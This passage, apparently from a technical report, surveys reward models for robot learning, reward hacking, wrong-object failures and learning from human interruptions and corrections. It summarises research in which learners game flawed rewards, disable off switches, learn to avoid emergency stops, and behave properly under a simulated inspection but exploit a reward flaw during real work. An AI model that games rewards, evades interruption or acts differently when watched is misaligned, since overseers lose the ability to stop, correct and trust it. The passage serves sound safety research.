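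Lee and colleagues then trained a real robot arm with rewards from three different judges and tested each result 20 times. When a person gave the rewards, the arm's success rate at putting a toy monkey on a towel rose from 5% to 75%. It reached 50% with RoboReward and only 10% with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model built for robotics. On a drawer-opening task, the success rate rose from 10% to 90% with the person, 80% with RoboReward and 45% with Gemini.

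The paper's error analysis examines three of Gemini's mistakes. The model gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt in which the gripper missed the handle and the drawer stayed shut, but a 2 to one in which the robot did open the drawer. It also gave a 5 to an attempt that ended with the toy still hanging above the towel. When the researchers asked the model to describe the first video, it described fingers closing around the handle and the arm dragging the box, neither of which the video clearly showed. The model seems to have filled in what usually happens in such a scene. Three hand-picked examples from one 2025 model cannot give an error rate, but they illustrate how a judge can recognise every object in a scene and still get the outcome wrong.

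*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes training a real robot arm with the smaller version of RoboReward, which often gave full marks when the arm picked up the wrong object. The high score ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. Training with RoboReward raised the arm's success rate from 20% to 55%, while training with the paper's own reward model, also called Robometer, raised it to 85% in 45 minutes or less.

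Robometer learned from more than a million recorded attempts by 21 kinds of robot. In part of its training, it had to pick the better of two attempts at a task, which made failed attempts useful even when nobody had graded them. It also trained on videos that ran partly backwards, to teach it that progress can be lost, and on videos paired with the wrong instruction, which it had to score 0. This training might have been expected to help Robometer handle wrong objects well.

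### Opening the wrong drawer

*CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) tested this with a simulated arm that had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 millimetres. (The first author is Jiaxuan Luo of Johns Hopkins University, not AgiBot's Jianlan Luo.) The upper drawer was already partly open. The researchers counted a *wrong-object failure* if the arm pulled the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further and failed to open the middle one.

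The arm started with a policy learned by imitation, which opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of attempts and had a wrong-object failure in 14.1%. The policy then went through 40 rounds of reinforcement learning, with 126 attempts per round. The reward was the probability of success that Robometer estimated from eight images.

As a control, the team repeated the training with a reward based on the simulator's exact record of how far the middle drawer had moved, and kept everything else the same. They ran both versions five times and tested each resulting policy on the same 512 attempts. They also ran the training three times with RoboReward's larger version. The table gives the average changes in percentage points.

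| Source of the reward | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's own measurement | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Training with Robometer made the arm better at its task but also raised wrong-object failures from one in seven attempts to one in four. In the control runs, these failures rose only slightly, within the margin of error. Only the reward differed, so it caused the larger rise. The result held whether the team set the limit for the upper drawer at 5 millimetres or 40.

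The researchers next ran policies from the simulation on a real arm, a Franka Research 3, in front of a matching cabinet. They did no further training on the real arm, so the trials tested transfer from simulation rather than learning on hardware. The initial policy had 120 trials, and each group of three trained policies had 120 in total. The initial policy made wrong-object failures in 8.3% of trials, compared with 24.2% for the Robometer-trained policies and 10.0% for the control policies. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with the control. The 14-point gap in wrong-object failures between the two rewards is uncertain, with a range of about 4 to 25 points. However, each of the three Robometer policies opened the wrong drawer more often than any of the control policies.

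Luo and colleagues tested what Robometer's scores depended on by rescoring stored attempts with different instructions. When the instruction was to pick up a cup, almost every score fell to near zero. When the instruction was to open the top drawer, attempts that had opened the middle drawer scored higher on average (0.75) than attempts that had opened the top one (0.60). The score reflected the kind of task but not which drawer the instruction named. RoboReward had the same weakness.

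### Why the usual checks missed it

Engineers usually trust a reward model if it separates successes from failures and the robot's success rate goes up during training, and Robometer met both conditions.

A standard measure for the first check is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Robometer reached 0.850 on the initial policy's attempts, but only 0.539 when successes were compared only with wrong-object failures.

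The overall figure is an average over the different kinds of failure. Of the 424 failures, 72 involved the wrong drawer, and most of the other 352 made little progress at all. Robometer separated successes from those other failures well, at 0.914. The average is therefore

(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 = 0.850.

Most of this sum comes from the easy failures, so the overall figure would still have been about 0.76 even if every wrong-object failure had scored above every success. A single accuracy figure can therefore hide a complete failure on the cases that matter.

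The second check passed because most of the initial policy's attempts were poor and scored low. Training replaced some of them with successes and wrong-object failures, both of which scored well. In another set of runs, which started from a policy already trained with reward models, the team compared each test attempt before and after training. Among attempts that had failed in some other way before training, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures.

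### The arithmetic of a flawed reward

A short calculation predicts which outcomes will grow. Let p₀ be the probability of a particular attempt under the initial policy, p its probability after training and *r* its reward. Many training methods raise the average reward while limiting how far the policy moves from where it started. In an idealised form, they maximise

Σ p · r − β · Σ p · log(p / p₀).

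The second sum, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if training changes nothing and grows as the new probabilities move away from the old ones. The number β sets how strongly this movement is penalised, so when β is small, training pushes harder to raise the reward.

The probabilities must add up to 1, so one attempt can become more likely only at the expense of others. At the maximum, no such shift brings any gain, which means that r − β · log(p / p₀) has the same value for every attempt. Solving this for p gives the rule:

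p is proportional to p₀ · exp(r / β).

It can be tried on the drawer results, where successes had an average Robometer score of 0.64 and wrong-object failures 0.61. The overall average was 0.32, which implies about 0.18 for the remaining failures. The table assumes that β = 1 and that every attempt had the average score of its class.

| Outcome | Share before | Score | exp(score) | Share × exp(score) | Share after |
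|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 1.90 | 0.326 | 23.2% |
| Wrong drawer | 14.1% | 0.61 | 1.84 | 0.260 | 18.4% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 1.20 | 0.822 | 58.4% |

The last column shows each product divided by the sum of the products, 1.408. Successes rise to about 23% and wrong-object failures to about 18%, while the share of other failures falls. With β = 0.5, the first two figures become about 30% and 23%, not far from the 27% and 25% that Robometer training produced.

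With gentle training, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the overall average, here 0.32. Wrong-object failures can therefore become more common even if they score lower than successes. The ratio of successes to wrong-object failures changes only by a factor of exp(0.03/β), a change of about 3% when β is 1, so training with this reward almost fails to separate the two.

Real training does not follow the formula exactly. When Luo and colleagues applied it to the scores of individual attempts, it predicted that successes would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2. Across all eight of their runs with Robometer, the actual rises were 10.0 and 10.2 points. The formula can only change how often the initial policy's existing behaviours occur, whereas training can also create new ones.

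Strong optimization pressure can produce the classic symptom of reward hacking, in which the score rises while actual performance falls. In a separate experiment, the policy stayed frozen, and training could only choose which of 24 fixed noise patterns to feed into it. In one run, the average Robometer score rose from 0.30 to 0.79, but over 64 test attempts, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 and successes fell from 12 to 4.

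### A prediction about coloured cubes

It is easy to explain results after seeing them, so the team also made predictions in advance. A simulated arm had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube lay nearby. The initial policy selected a cube mostly by its position and made little use of colour, a shortcut like those described in the previous section. When the arm stacked the decoy, it usually did so instead of stacking the red cube, so the relevant comparison was between those two outcomes rather than with the overall average.

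Robometer also used a shortcut, giving higher scores to stacks that used the cube from the second of the two positions, whichever cube that was. When the decoy was nearly red, position affected the score more than colour did. If that decoy lay in the second position, wrong stacks averaged 0.67 and correct ones 0.55. Luo and colleagues predicted that training would increase wrong stacks with the cubes placed this way. They predicted no increase if the cubes swapped places, or if the red cube stayed in the first position but training mixed nearly red decoys with blue ones.

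All three predictions were right. In the flagged placement, Robometer training raised wrong stacks from 20% to 69%, while training on the simulator's own record of success eliminated them. In the other two placements, Robometer training eliminated wrong stacks and raised success to 88% and 84%. The same reward model therefore produced a good or bad policy depending on how the cubes were arranged.

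### Checking a reward before training

Designers can use the rule as a test before training begins. They let the initial policy make a few hundred attempts, sort these into successes, wrong-object failures and other failures, and score every attempt with the reward model. If the wrong-object failures have a higher average score than the attempts they could replace, training will probably make these failures more common.

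The test needed between 120 and 512 attempts in these experiments, compared with 5,040 for one training run. It was right in all nine cases Luo and colleagues examined, and they made seven of the nine predictions before training. It was also right on video from the real arm, where the initial policy's wrong-object failures averaged 0.59, compared with an average of 0.10 across all its attempts.

In the connector cell, an engineer could let the untrained arm make 300 presses and examine the boards under a magnifier. If the scores averaged 0.7 for tilted presses and 0.5 for all presses, the engineer would need to fix the reward before training the arm.

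But somebody has to think of tilted presses to count them. The initial policy must also make some, because a failure that appears only after a week of training has no average score at the start. Designers must also judge correctly which outcomes compete with each other. In the flagged cube placement, wrong stacks scored higher than both the correct stacks and the overall average, but in other cases the two comparisons could disagree. Finally, nine correct answers from two simulated tasks are weak evidence that the test would work in a factory.

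### A repair that works in simulation

Luo and colleagues also fixed the drawer reward without labelling any attempts. After each simulated attempt, they put every object that the instruction did not name back where it had started, then rendered the eight images again and gave them to Robometer. The upper drawer always appeared in its original position, so pulling it earned no reward. The average score for wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27.

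Training with this re-rendered reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, almost the same as training with the simulator's own measurement. Wrong stacks disappeared in the cube placement where they had risen to 69%, and success there rose from 19% to 82%. On the real arm, the new policies had wrong-object failures in 10.8% of trials. As a control, the team re-rendered the images without moving anything back, and the wrong-object failures returned.

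The team also tried a simpler repair, giving no reward if any unnamed object moved by more than a millimetre. But 85 of the initial policy's 88 successes had nudged another drawer by at least that much, so the rule removed the reward for nearly all of them. After training, the number of successes dropped from 88 to 25 out of 512.

The re-rendering method needs a simulator, because a factory camera cannot film an attempt again with the other objects put back. It can still help a robot that trains in simulation before deployment. The method also corrects only one kind of error. A connector tilted in the right socket would keep its high score, because the instruction names both the connector and the socket.

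Re-rendering also has the drawback of hiding side effects. An arm that drags the upper drawer out while opening the middle one appears to have done the job perfectly. The share of all attempts, successful or not, that pulled the upper drawer rose by 4.7 percentage points with the re-rendered reward and by 5.0 with the reward based on the simulator's measurement of the middle drawer. Neither reward penalised this, so a factory that cares about the upper drawer would have to include it in the score.

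### Would a better reward model be enough?

There is good evidence that better reward models would solve part of the problem. Lee and colleagues trained simulated robots with reward models of varying accuracy and found a strong correlation (0.83) between a model's accuracy and the robot's eventual success. In the control runs of the drawer experiment, an accurate reward also largely prevented the damage.

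A small model can also provide an accurate reward. Luo and colleagues trained a small classifier to recognise success on the drawer task, using 384 attempts that the simulator had labelled. In the runs that started from the policy with earlier reward-model training, Robometer raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8. Using the classifier as the reward raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures. Multiplying the classifier's score by Robometer's was no better than using the classifier alone.

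The classifier had an advantage, though, because some of its training examples came from policies that had already practised against a reward model, so it had learned from the mistakes that such practice produces. General-purpose reward models rarely get data like this. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, blame the shortage of recorded failures for much of the trouble. They tested whether three reward models ranked pairs of real robot attempts in the same order as human judges, where chance agreement is 50%. The models agreed with people 72% to 77% of the time on simple pick-and-place tasks, but only 52% to 62% of the time on tasks with tools. In one example, a robot lifted a lid and knocked it into a bowl it had been told to avoid, and the predicted reward kept rising through the collision.

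Tian and colleagues found that showing a model a few videos of real failures brought its rankings closer to people's. But adding more failures may not be enough, since Robometer was trained on many and still mixed up the drawers. Its training data probably had too few examples of the right action on the wrong object, which Luo and colleagues recommend adding.

Progress since then has been uneven. Liang, Lin and colleagues tested 27 automatic judges on 1,117 videos of real robots for their November 2026 survey, *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*. The judges included recent general-purpose models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. When comparing finished attempts at the same task, the best judges picked the most complete one at least three quarters of the time, where chance would give less than half.

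The judges did much worse at following an attempt as it unfolded. The general-purpose models often noticed when a robot dropped something, but they flagged wrong placements hardly more often than they raised false alarms. Unlike a drop, a wrong placement looks like progress unless the judge checks it against the instruction. Larger versions of the same model scored much like smaller ones, so size alone does not seem to solve the problem. None of the judges could report that the camera had missed the decisive moment.

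A model that judges success can also lose accuracy when it moves to a new site. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) trained a model to decide whether an attempt had succeeded. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures, was 95.2% on new recordings of a robot already in its training data, but 78.2% on robots and laboratories that were new to it. The model Chen started from scored 79.4% on the latter recordings, so the extra robot training had not helped there. Chen did not use the model as a reward for training, which would have been a harder test.

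A reward model has to be much better for reinforcement learning than for picking the better of two finished attempts. When it only picks between attempts, occasional mistakes do little harm, and the survey by Liang and colleagues finds the strongest judges good enough for that. In reinforcement learning, training pushes the robot towards whatever behaviour the model overrates. The model also has to be accurate on the attempts the robot will make after training, which may be unlike anything in the test set.

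No model that relies only on a camera can detect every failure. The overhead picture in the connector cell does not show whether metal touches metal inside the socket, so even the best possible model would have to guess from it. The test station can measure the contact, but a half-seated connector may still pass. Luo and colleagues recommend monitoring training with a measurement that is independent of the reward. For the connector arm, someone could take twenty boards from each shift and pull on the connectors with a force gauge. The results would have to stay out of the reward, or the arm might learn to insert connectors in a way that passes the pull test but fails in some other way.

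## When interruptions, corrections and demonstrations become lessons

When an operator stops the connector arm because a colleague has reached across the work surface, the stop cuts short a press that would have succeeded. The arm learns from the record of that press, even though the operator did not intend to teach it anything. Deliberate teaching has side effects too. A correction can come too late to show the robot how to avoid the mistake, and a demonstration includes the worker's habits as well as the task. The robot can then learn unwanted behaviour even if the reward is accurate.

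### The warehouse robot that stayed inside

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the standard example. A warehouse robot can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry boxes in for a reward of 1, because the outside job matters more. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors, so the trip earns 0. The reward ranks the two jobs correctly, but the robot may still learn to stay inside, depending on how it estimates the value of going out.

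Two classic learning methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep a table of estimates Q(s, a), the reward to expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each step they move the estimate towards a new target, by a fraction α called the learning rate:

Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)]

Sarsa: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · Q(s′, a′)]

Here *r* is the reward just received and s′ is the next situation. Q-learning uses the highest estimated value of any action available in s′, while Sarsa uses the estimated value of a′, the action that actually followed.

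Suppose each job is a separate attempt and γ is 1. Once outside, the robot either carries a box, worth 1, or gets shut down, worth 0, and the log records the shutdown as the robot's own action. Sarsa's target for going out is 1 after a dry trip and 0 after a wet one. The average is 0.5, less than the 0.6 for staying in, so the robot stays in. Q-learning uses the value of the best action available outside, whether or not the robot took it, so it values going out at 1 and the robot keeps going out.

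Sarsa's estimate is the better forecast of the reward the robot will get while the interruptions continue, and a robot using it would prefer to stay in whenever people interrupted more than 40% of trips. Orseau and Armstrong object that the interruptions are not part of the job, so they should not affect which job the robot prefers.

### What safe interruptibility guarantees

Orseau and Armstrong describe interruptions with three ingredients. A function I specifies when to interrupt the robot, and a substitute policy π_INT, such as standing still, takes over while the interruption lasts. The number θ is the probability that the robot obeys once somebody has pressed the button. If π is the robot's own policy, its actual behaviour is the mixture

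θ · I · π_INT + (1 − θ · I) · π.

The policy π is *safely interruptible* if, for any choice of I and π_INT, some schedule of θ rising towards 1 still lets π become optimal for the uninterrupted task. The robot then obeys interruptions but learns as though it will never be interrupted again, so it has no reason to avoid or seek interruptions.

Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible but Sarsa is not. A small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too, which is to compute its target using an action drawn from the robot's own uninterrupted policy instead of the action taken next. They also proved a weaker version of the property for an idealised learner that can handle any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, so great ability does not by itself rule out safe interruptibility.

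They left open whether the property extends to methods that search for a better policy directly. Policy-gradient methods, which make actions that led to reward more likely, are one such family. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) groups them with Sarsa as unsafe unless modified. They are relevant here because recent vision-language-action models use them for further training after pretraining, according to *PACER* (2026), a paper on robotic disassembly.

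The proofs also need conditions that a factory does not meet.

| Condition | In the connector cell |
|---|---|
| The situations are finite in number, and the robot can get from any one to any other | Camera images hardly ever repeat, and a worn gripper does not recover |
| The robot keeps trying every action in every situation | Some actions would break the board or the arm |
| The learning rate shrinks towards zero | An arm that must adapt to new parts has to keep learning |
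| Interruptions depend only on the current situation | Stops also depend on the operator, the shift and what happened a minute ago |
| Early in training, the robot sometimes ignores the stop button | A button that protects people has to work every time |

Orseau and Armstrong consider the fourth condition convenient but unnecessary for most of their results. The last condition is harder to drop, because a robot that people always stop at the same point never learns what reward it would have received by continuing. In one of their schedules, the robot obeys with probability 1 − c/√n on its *n*th visit to a situation. If c is 1, it has a one-in-ten chance of ignoring a stop on the hundredth visit and a one-in-a-hundred chance on the ten-thousandth. A smaller c makes the robot more obedient but slows the exploration that the proof relies on.

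Many current robot systems make the same change as the repaired Sarsa by training their critics on actions drawn from the policy instead of the actions in the log. But the proofs cover tables of estimates, and no such guarantee exists for the neural networks these systems use.

### How the log records a stop

Even Q-learning ignores interruptions only if the log records them in the right form. Suppose the warehouse log records that the robot chose to carry a box and that a shutdown then happened. Carrying a box now earns 1 half the time and 0 the other half, so the best action outside is worth 0.5. Q-learning then keeps the robot indoors too, although the weather and the learning method are the same as before.

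When a safety limit cuts a press short in the connector cell, the log can record either the movement the policy commanded or the movement the arm made. If it records the commanded movement, training treats the safety limit as a property of the task, and the arm may learn to work around it.

In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) tested several learning methods in small simulated grids. In one grid, the learner could disable its off switch on the way to a goal. In another, it could collect a small reward by drinking whisky, after which many of its moves became random. Q-learning and the repaired Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky, while ordinary Sarsa and an evolutionary method did the opposite. A method that disregards human overrides also disregards damage to its controls, unless the designers record the two differently.

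Inspections can influence learning in the same way. In a third test, a supervisor simulated the learner's policy before allowing real work, and stopped the work if the simulated learner exploited a flaw in the reward. In all 100 training runs, the evolutionary method produced a policy that did the task properly in the simulation but exploited the flaw during real work.

A stop can affect learning even if nobody gives it a score. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) trained a simulated spacecraft to land under a supervisor that could trigger an emergency stop. In one experiment, the stops ended the attempt but carried no penalty. The policy still learned to avoid them, and its landing success collapsed.

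How a log records an interruption affects what the critic learns from it. Suppose a fire drill stops the connector arm one movement before the final push, which earns a reward of 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. If the log marks the stop as the end of the task, the critic's target for the last movement is 0, because no later reward is counted. If the log marks the recording as cut short, the target includes γ times the critic's estimate for the next situation, which gives 0.9 if that estimate is accurate. Pronovost and colleagues recommend the second treatment. It keeps the critic from learning that the last movement was worthless, but if the robot caused the stop, training needs another signal that its behaviour was bad.

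Deleting every interrupted attempt can bias the remaining data, although it looks simpler. It does little harm if passing forklifts caused the stops. But if a fast press jams half the time and the operator stops every jam, the fast press succeeds in every remaining record. Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted histories is likely to introduce its own bias.

Robots that share a workspace can also learn from each other's interruptions. In *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road. The passenger in the front car often brakes, which slows both cars, but is afraid to brake when the car behind is close. The second car therefore learns to tailgate. Giving each car a method that is safe on its own does not prevent this. El Mhamdi and colleagues proved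 that deleting the affected observations restores their version of the guarantee, provided the learners can detect each other's interruptions. In their model, a person interrupts before the learner picks its action, so the deletion cannot favour actions that happened to turn out well.

### Interventions as deliberate lessons

A robot that ignored every intervention would need the same correction repeatedly. People step in where the policy is weak, so a few minutes of their corrections can improve it more than hours of ordinary recordings. The Berkeley assembly arms and the plug-inserting arm described earlier both had this kind of help. The approach also appeals to factories because the people who know the job can do the teaching. Reimagine Robotics markets its robots on that basis.

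Some methods treat a takeover as a small demonstration and train the policy to imitate it. Others treat the intervention itself as a penalty, but a penalty alone can fail to specify the task. In another of Pronovost and colleagues' experiments, the supervisor stopped the spacecraft if it descended too fast near the ground. A policy trained only to avoid stops learned to stay away from the ground, so it never landed. The equivalent for the connector arm would be to hover above the board without doing its task.

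Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, use corrections differently, as hints about what to try next. They first recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot on three tasks, collecting about 40,000 steps under human control. People tended to step in when the robot had stopped making progress, and not particularly when its latest movement was bad. Their corrections were often poor. On average, the corrections were further from the best available movement than those in ordinary demonstrations were, and they did not consistently bring the robot closer to success.

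The resulting method works in a loop. The robot attempts the task, and a person may take over. Software stores every step with its ordinary reward, and adds a bonus *b* to each step that the person controlled. It then trains two critics on the stored steps:

Task critic's target: r + γ · Q_task(s′, a′)

Optimistic critic's target: r + b + γ · Q_task(s′, a′)

Here a′ is a movement drawn from the current policy. The policy then shifts towards movements that the optimistic critic rates highly and, more weakly, towards copying the person's movements. The robot uses the updated policy for its next attempt. As people intervene less often, steps with bonuses make up less of the data, and the optimistic critic approaches the ordinary one.

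The second critic prevents the bonus from rewarding mistakes. With only one critic, the bonus would also raise the value of the steps before the takeover, including the error that caused it. If b is 0.5, γ is 0.9 and a rescue lasts ten steps, the ten bonuses would add about 2.9 to the value of the error, compared with a reward of 1 for completing the task. The robot could then learn to make errors in order to be rescued. In the Q-OIL targets, the bonus never enters the task critic, so it affects only the steps that receive it. When the researchers removed this separation in simulation, larger bonuses led to lower success rates.

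On three tasks with a real arm, Q-OIL had success rates 10–50% higher than the methods it was compared with and needed almost 30% less human effort. The team also used it to improve pretrained vision-language-action models on two-armed robots. With Q-OIL, the robots put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 50% of 30 attempts, while the best competing method never completed the task. They poured coffee beans from a test tube in 70% of ten attempts, compared with 30%. These were small laboratory trials, and only one person supervised each of the first three tasks. The method also gives a bad correction the same bonus as a good one, and a neural network spreads the effect to similar situations.

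### Late stops and irrelevant stops

If an operator waits until a connector is about to snap before pulling the arm back, the recording shows how to rescue a badly tilted connector but not how to notice the tilt while it is still small. An arm that learns from this recording will keep tilting connectors and get better at rescuing them at the last second.

Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, used a simulated humanoid to measure how delays in expert intervention affect learning. The expert was a trained policy. They trained the same imitation method on three equally large sets of expert data that differed in how late the expert had stepped in. The average score was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with medium delays and 3,343 with long ones. The measure of attempts that ended early roughly tripled between the first set and the last. In the paper's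 driving simulations, where people supervised, unplanned delays arose because people were sometimes inattentive and sometimes waited to see whether the car would recover.

To use late interventions better, Zhu and colleagues asked the supervisor to rate each one on a four-point scale, from a minor mistake to a crash that had already happened. They used the ratings to train a model to estimate how risky each movement was. On a simulated motorway, the resulting policy crashed or left the road on 34% of drives, compared with 85% for imitation alone. A method that treated everything more than 30 steps before an intervention as good driving failed on every drive. The advantage was much smaller at a busy intersection, at 40% against 45%.

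Pronovost and colleagues tested late, false and missed stops in the landing simulation. They compared a policy trained only on penalties for stops with one that also had to stay close to its starting policy, which already had some ability to land.

| Emergency stops | Success, penalty only | Success, penalty plus starting policy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and immediate | 62% | 99% |
| 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
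| A false stop in about 80% of attempts | 47% | 92% |
| A false stop in about 99% of attempts | 59% | 61% |
| 80% of the steps that deserve a stop get none | 31% | 99% |

The penalty-only figures vary a lot between runs, so the differences within that column are approximate. The results in the second column are encouraging, but they depend on a starting policy that contains real information about the task. When the researchers started with a policy that had learned only from stops, its success rate stayed near 50% despite further training. All the supervisors were simulated, and their errors were more regular than a tired person's would be.

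If operators stop a robot arm only on some shifts, it can learn to act differently when it detects signs of those shifts. Suppose a firm press makes a good connection 95% of the time and a gentle one 80%. The day operator stops 30% of the good firm presses because they crack loudly, and the software again scores each stop as a failure. Firm presses then have a recorded success rate of 66.5% by day and 95% at night. If the arm's data contain no clue about the shift, it uses firm presses throughout, because their average of 81% still beats the 80% for gentle ones. But if daylight from a window reaches the camera, the arm can learn to press gently by day and firmly at night. An engineer who tests it in the evening will see only the firm presses and miss the problem.

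### Sixty people and a robot arm

Methods that learn from corrections usually assume that people step in when the robot is about to make a mistake and leave it alone otherwise. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, Yale, 2025) tested this assumption with a real robot arm. Sixty people each supervised 64 attempts to put a coloured shape into the matching hole, and could push the arm towards the right place at any time.

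The study had six conditions with ten people in each. Either 25% or 75% of the robot's planned attempts would have succeeded. Half of the planned failures would have put the shape in a hole of the wrong colour, and the rest would have missed the holes. The arm's movements were short and efficient in some conditions, *legible* in others, and at first headed for the wrong place in the rest. Legible movements exaggerate the direction of travel so that an observer can guess the target early.

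The researchers told participants that the robot was learning from them and that their pay depended on its success. In fact, everyone received the maximum, and the robot followed a fixed plan, so the participants never saw a correction work.

The table gives the published averages. The timing figures cover efficient and legible movement, where the differences were significant.

| Measure | Poor robot (25%) | Good robot (75%) |
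|---|---|---|
| Time to first correction, efficient movement | 14.3 s | 13.5 s |
| Time to first correction, legible movement | 14.8 s | 13.6 s |
| Share of path remaining, efficient movement | 4.6% | 14.2% |
| Share of path remaining, legible movement | 4.4% | 16.1% |
| Planned failures that people did not correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Planned successes that people corrected | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| Failures among the attempts people left alone | 4.1% | 7.1% |

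People corrected the good robot about a second earlier than the poor one, when it had roughly three times as much of its path left. The team had expected people to trust the good robot for longer and so correct it later. It suggests that people hold a good robot to a higher standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt. Legible movement did not measurably improve people's judgement of whether the robot needed help. The statistical analysis treats each correction as independent, although the same person made many of them, so the p-values overstate the certainty of the timing results.

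Wang and colleagues also concluded that people miss more of a poor robot's failures, but their published rates contradict each other. They report that people missed 11.3% of the poor robot's failures, and that these missed failures made up 4.1% of the attempts people left uncorrected. Each person supervised 64 attempts by the poor robot, of which 48 were planned failures, so missing 11.3% means missing about 5.4. That is 8.5% of all 64 attempts, and it would be a larger share if people left fewer than 64 uncorrected. The 4.1% figure is therefore impossible if the 11.3% is right.

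The numbers fit well if the first and last of the three error measures were swapped. People would then have missed a larger share of the good robot's failures (7.1%) than of the poor robot's (4.1%), as the team originally predicted but contrary to what it concluded. The rates for unnecessary corrections may have a similar problem. If they are correct, nearly a quarter of all corrections to the good robot were unnecessary, compared with under 1% for the poor one, but the paper reports no such gap.

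People in the Yale study left some failures uncorrected and corrected some attempts that would have succeeded. Software that treats a lack of correction as approval will learn from some wrong labels, and how many will depend on how good the robot appears to be. The timing results also seem to conflict with Zhu and colleagues' assumption that people step in later as a robot improves. The study does not settle this, because each participant worked with only one robot, and it never improved.

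### Habits in demonstrations

Imitation learning copies whatever the recording contains, including things the worker would never consider part of the job. Suppose a worker pauses for two seconds before each press to look at the socket. At 30 pictures a second, the pause produces 60 nearly identical pictures. The recorded action is to stay still in 59 of them and to move in one.

The robot learns the worker's pause but not the check the worker was making. A policy that always picks the most common action will never start moving again. One that reproduces the recorded proportions will start moving with a probability of 1 in 60 at each reading. It will wait two seconds on average, but about 5% of the time it will still be waiting after six seconds.

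If a worn fixture makes workers nudge every board to the left, the arm will learn this workaround and may keep nudging boards after a technician replaces the fixture. Skipped checks are harder to find than workarounds because they leave nothing in the recording. Experienced workers may stop gauging boards from a reliable supplier, and an arm trained on their work will never learn to use the gauge. As with the tray-colour rule, a test on held-back recordings would not reveal the problem. Neither would a large collection of videos of workers who share the habit.

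No published study seems to have measured how often robots pick up pauses, workarounds or skipped checks from factory demonstrations. The closest evidence is about the quality of human input in general. In a study by Teegavarapu and colleagues, four people supervised simulated robots. A method that simply imitated their corrections learned something but did worse than Q-OIL, which treated the corrections as suggestions. The team also found that the corrections often used a different solution from the robot's final policy, such as grasping an object from the left instead of the right. Both can work, but a robot trained to copy a mixture of the two may hesitate between them.

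*BEE* (2026) uses the fact that people's corrections are more consistent in some directions of movement than in others. It trains a model to predict how a person would correct each proposed movement and how much such corrections vary. The policy follows the corrections closely where they are consistent and has more freedom where they vary. On three tasks with real robots, it succeeded 91.2% of the time on average, compared with 57.5% and 42.1% for two other methods. This should help when one operator's hand is unsteady, but not when every operator uses the same workaround, because their corrections would then be consistent.

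## When the robot's own actions shape its training data

Factory records describe a production line that people and machines were already correcting. If a connector starts to go in badly, a controller adds force or an operator steps in, and the database stores the result of the correction. A robot that learns from the database can easily reverse cause and effect.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes the same problem in hospitals. Patients with asthma had a lower predicted risk from pneumonia than other patients because doctors had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the prediction to give them less care would have put them in danger. Similarly, a supplier of poor connectors could have an excellent record in the production database if operators check its parts twice.

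Linköping University's *Computer Exercises in System Identification* (2023) explains that production plants usually record data during normal operation with a feedback controller running, because turning the controller off is expensive. The controller's actions therefore shape the data, and many standard methods of analysis give biased answers when applied to it.

### Learning the force backwards

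Suppose a conventional controller adjusts the connector arm's force during each press. Let *y* be the depth error in hundredths of a millimetre, positive if the connector sits too deep, and let *u* be the change from the standard force in newtons. The disturbance *d* is the error that the socket would cause at the standard force. The true process is

y = g · u + d,

where *g* is the effect of one extra newton. The controller presses harder when the connector is too shallow and more gently when it is too deep, so

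u = −K · y,

where *K* is the strength of its response. Rearranging this gives y = −u/K for every press, whatever the socket. All the recorded points therefore lie on one straight line, and a regression of *y* on *u* finds a slope of −1/K. The true effect *g* does not appear in the answer at all.

If g = 2 and K = 0.5, combining the two equations gives y = d/2 and u = −d/4. The log then looks like this.

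| Socket | Error at standard force (d) | Change in force (u) | Recorded error (y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very tight | −8 | +2 | −4 |
| Tight | −4 | +1 | −2 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Loose | +4 | −1 | +2 |
| Very loose | +8 | −2 | +4 |

An extra newton pushes the connector 2 hundredths deeper, but the regression estimate is that it leaves the connector 2 hundredths shallower. The estimate is wrong because the controller pressed hardest on the tightest sockets, where the connectors still ended up shallow. A robot that relied on it would adjust the force in the wrong direction. If a very tight socket left the connector 8 hundredths short, the robot would remove 4 newtons to correct the error, and the connector would end up 16 hundredths short.

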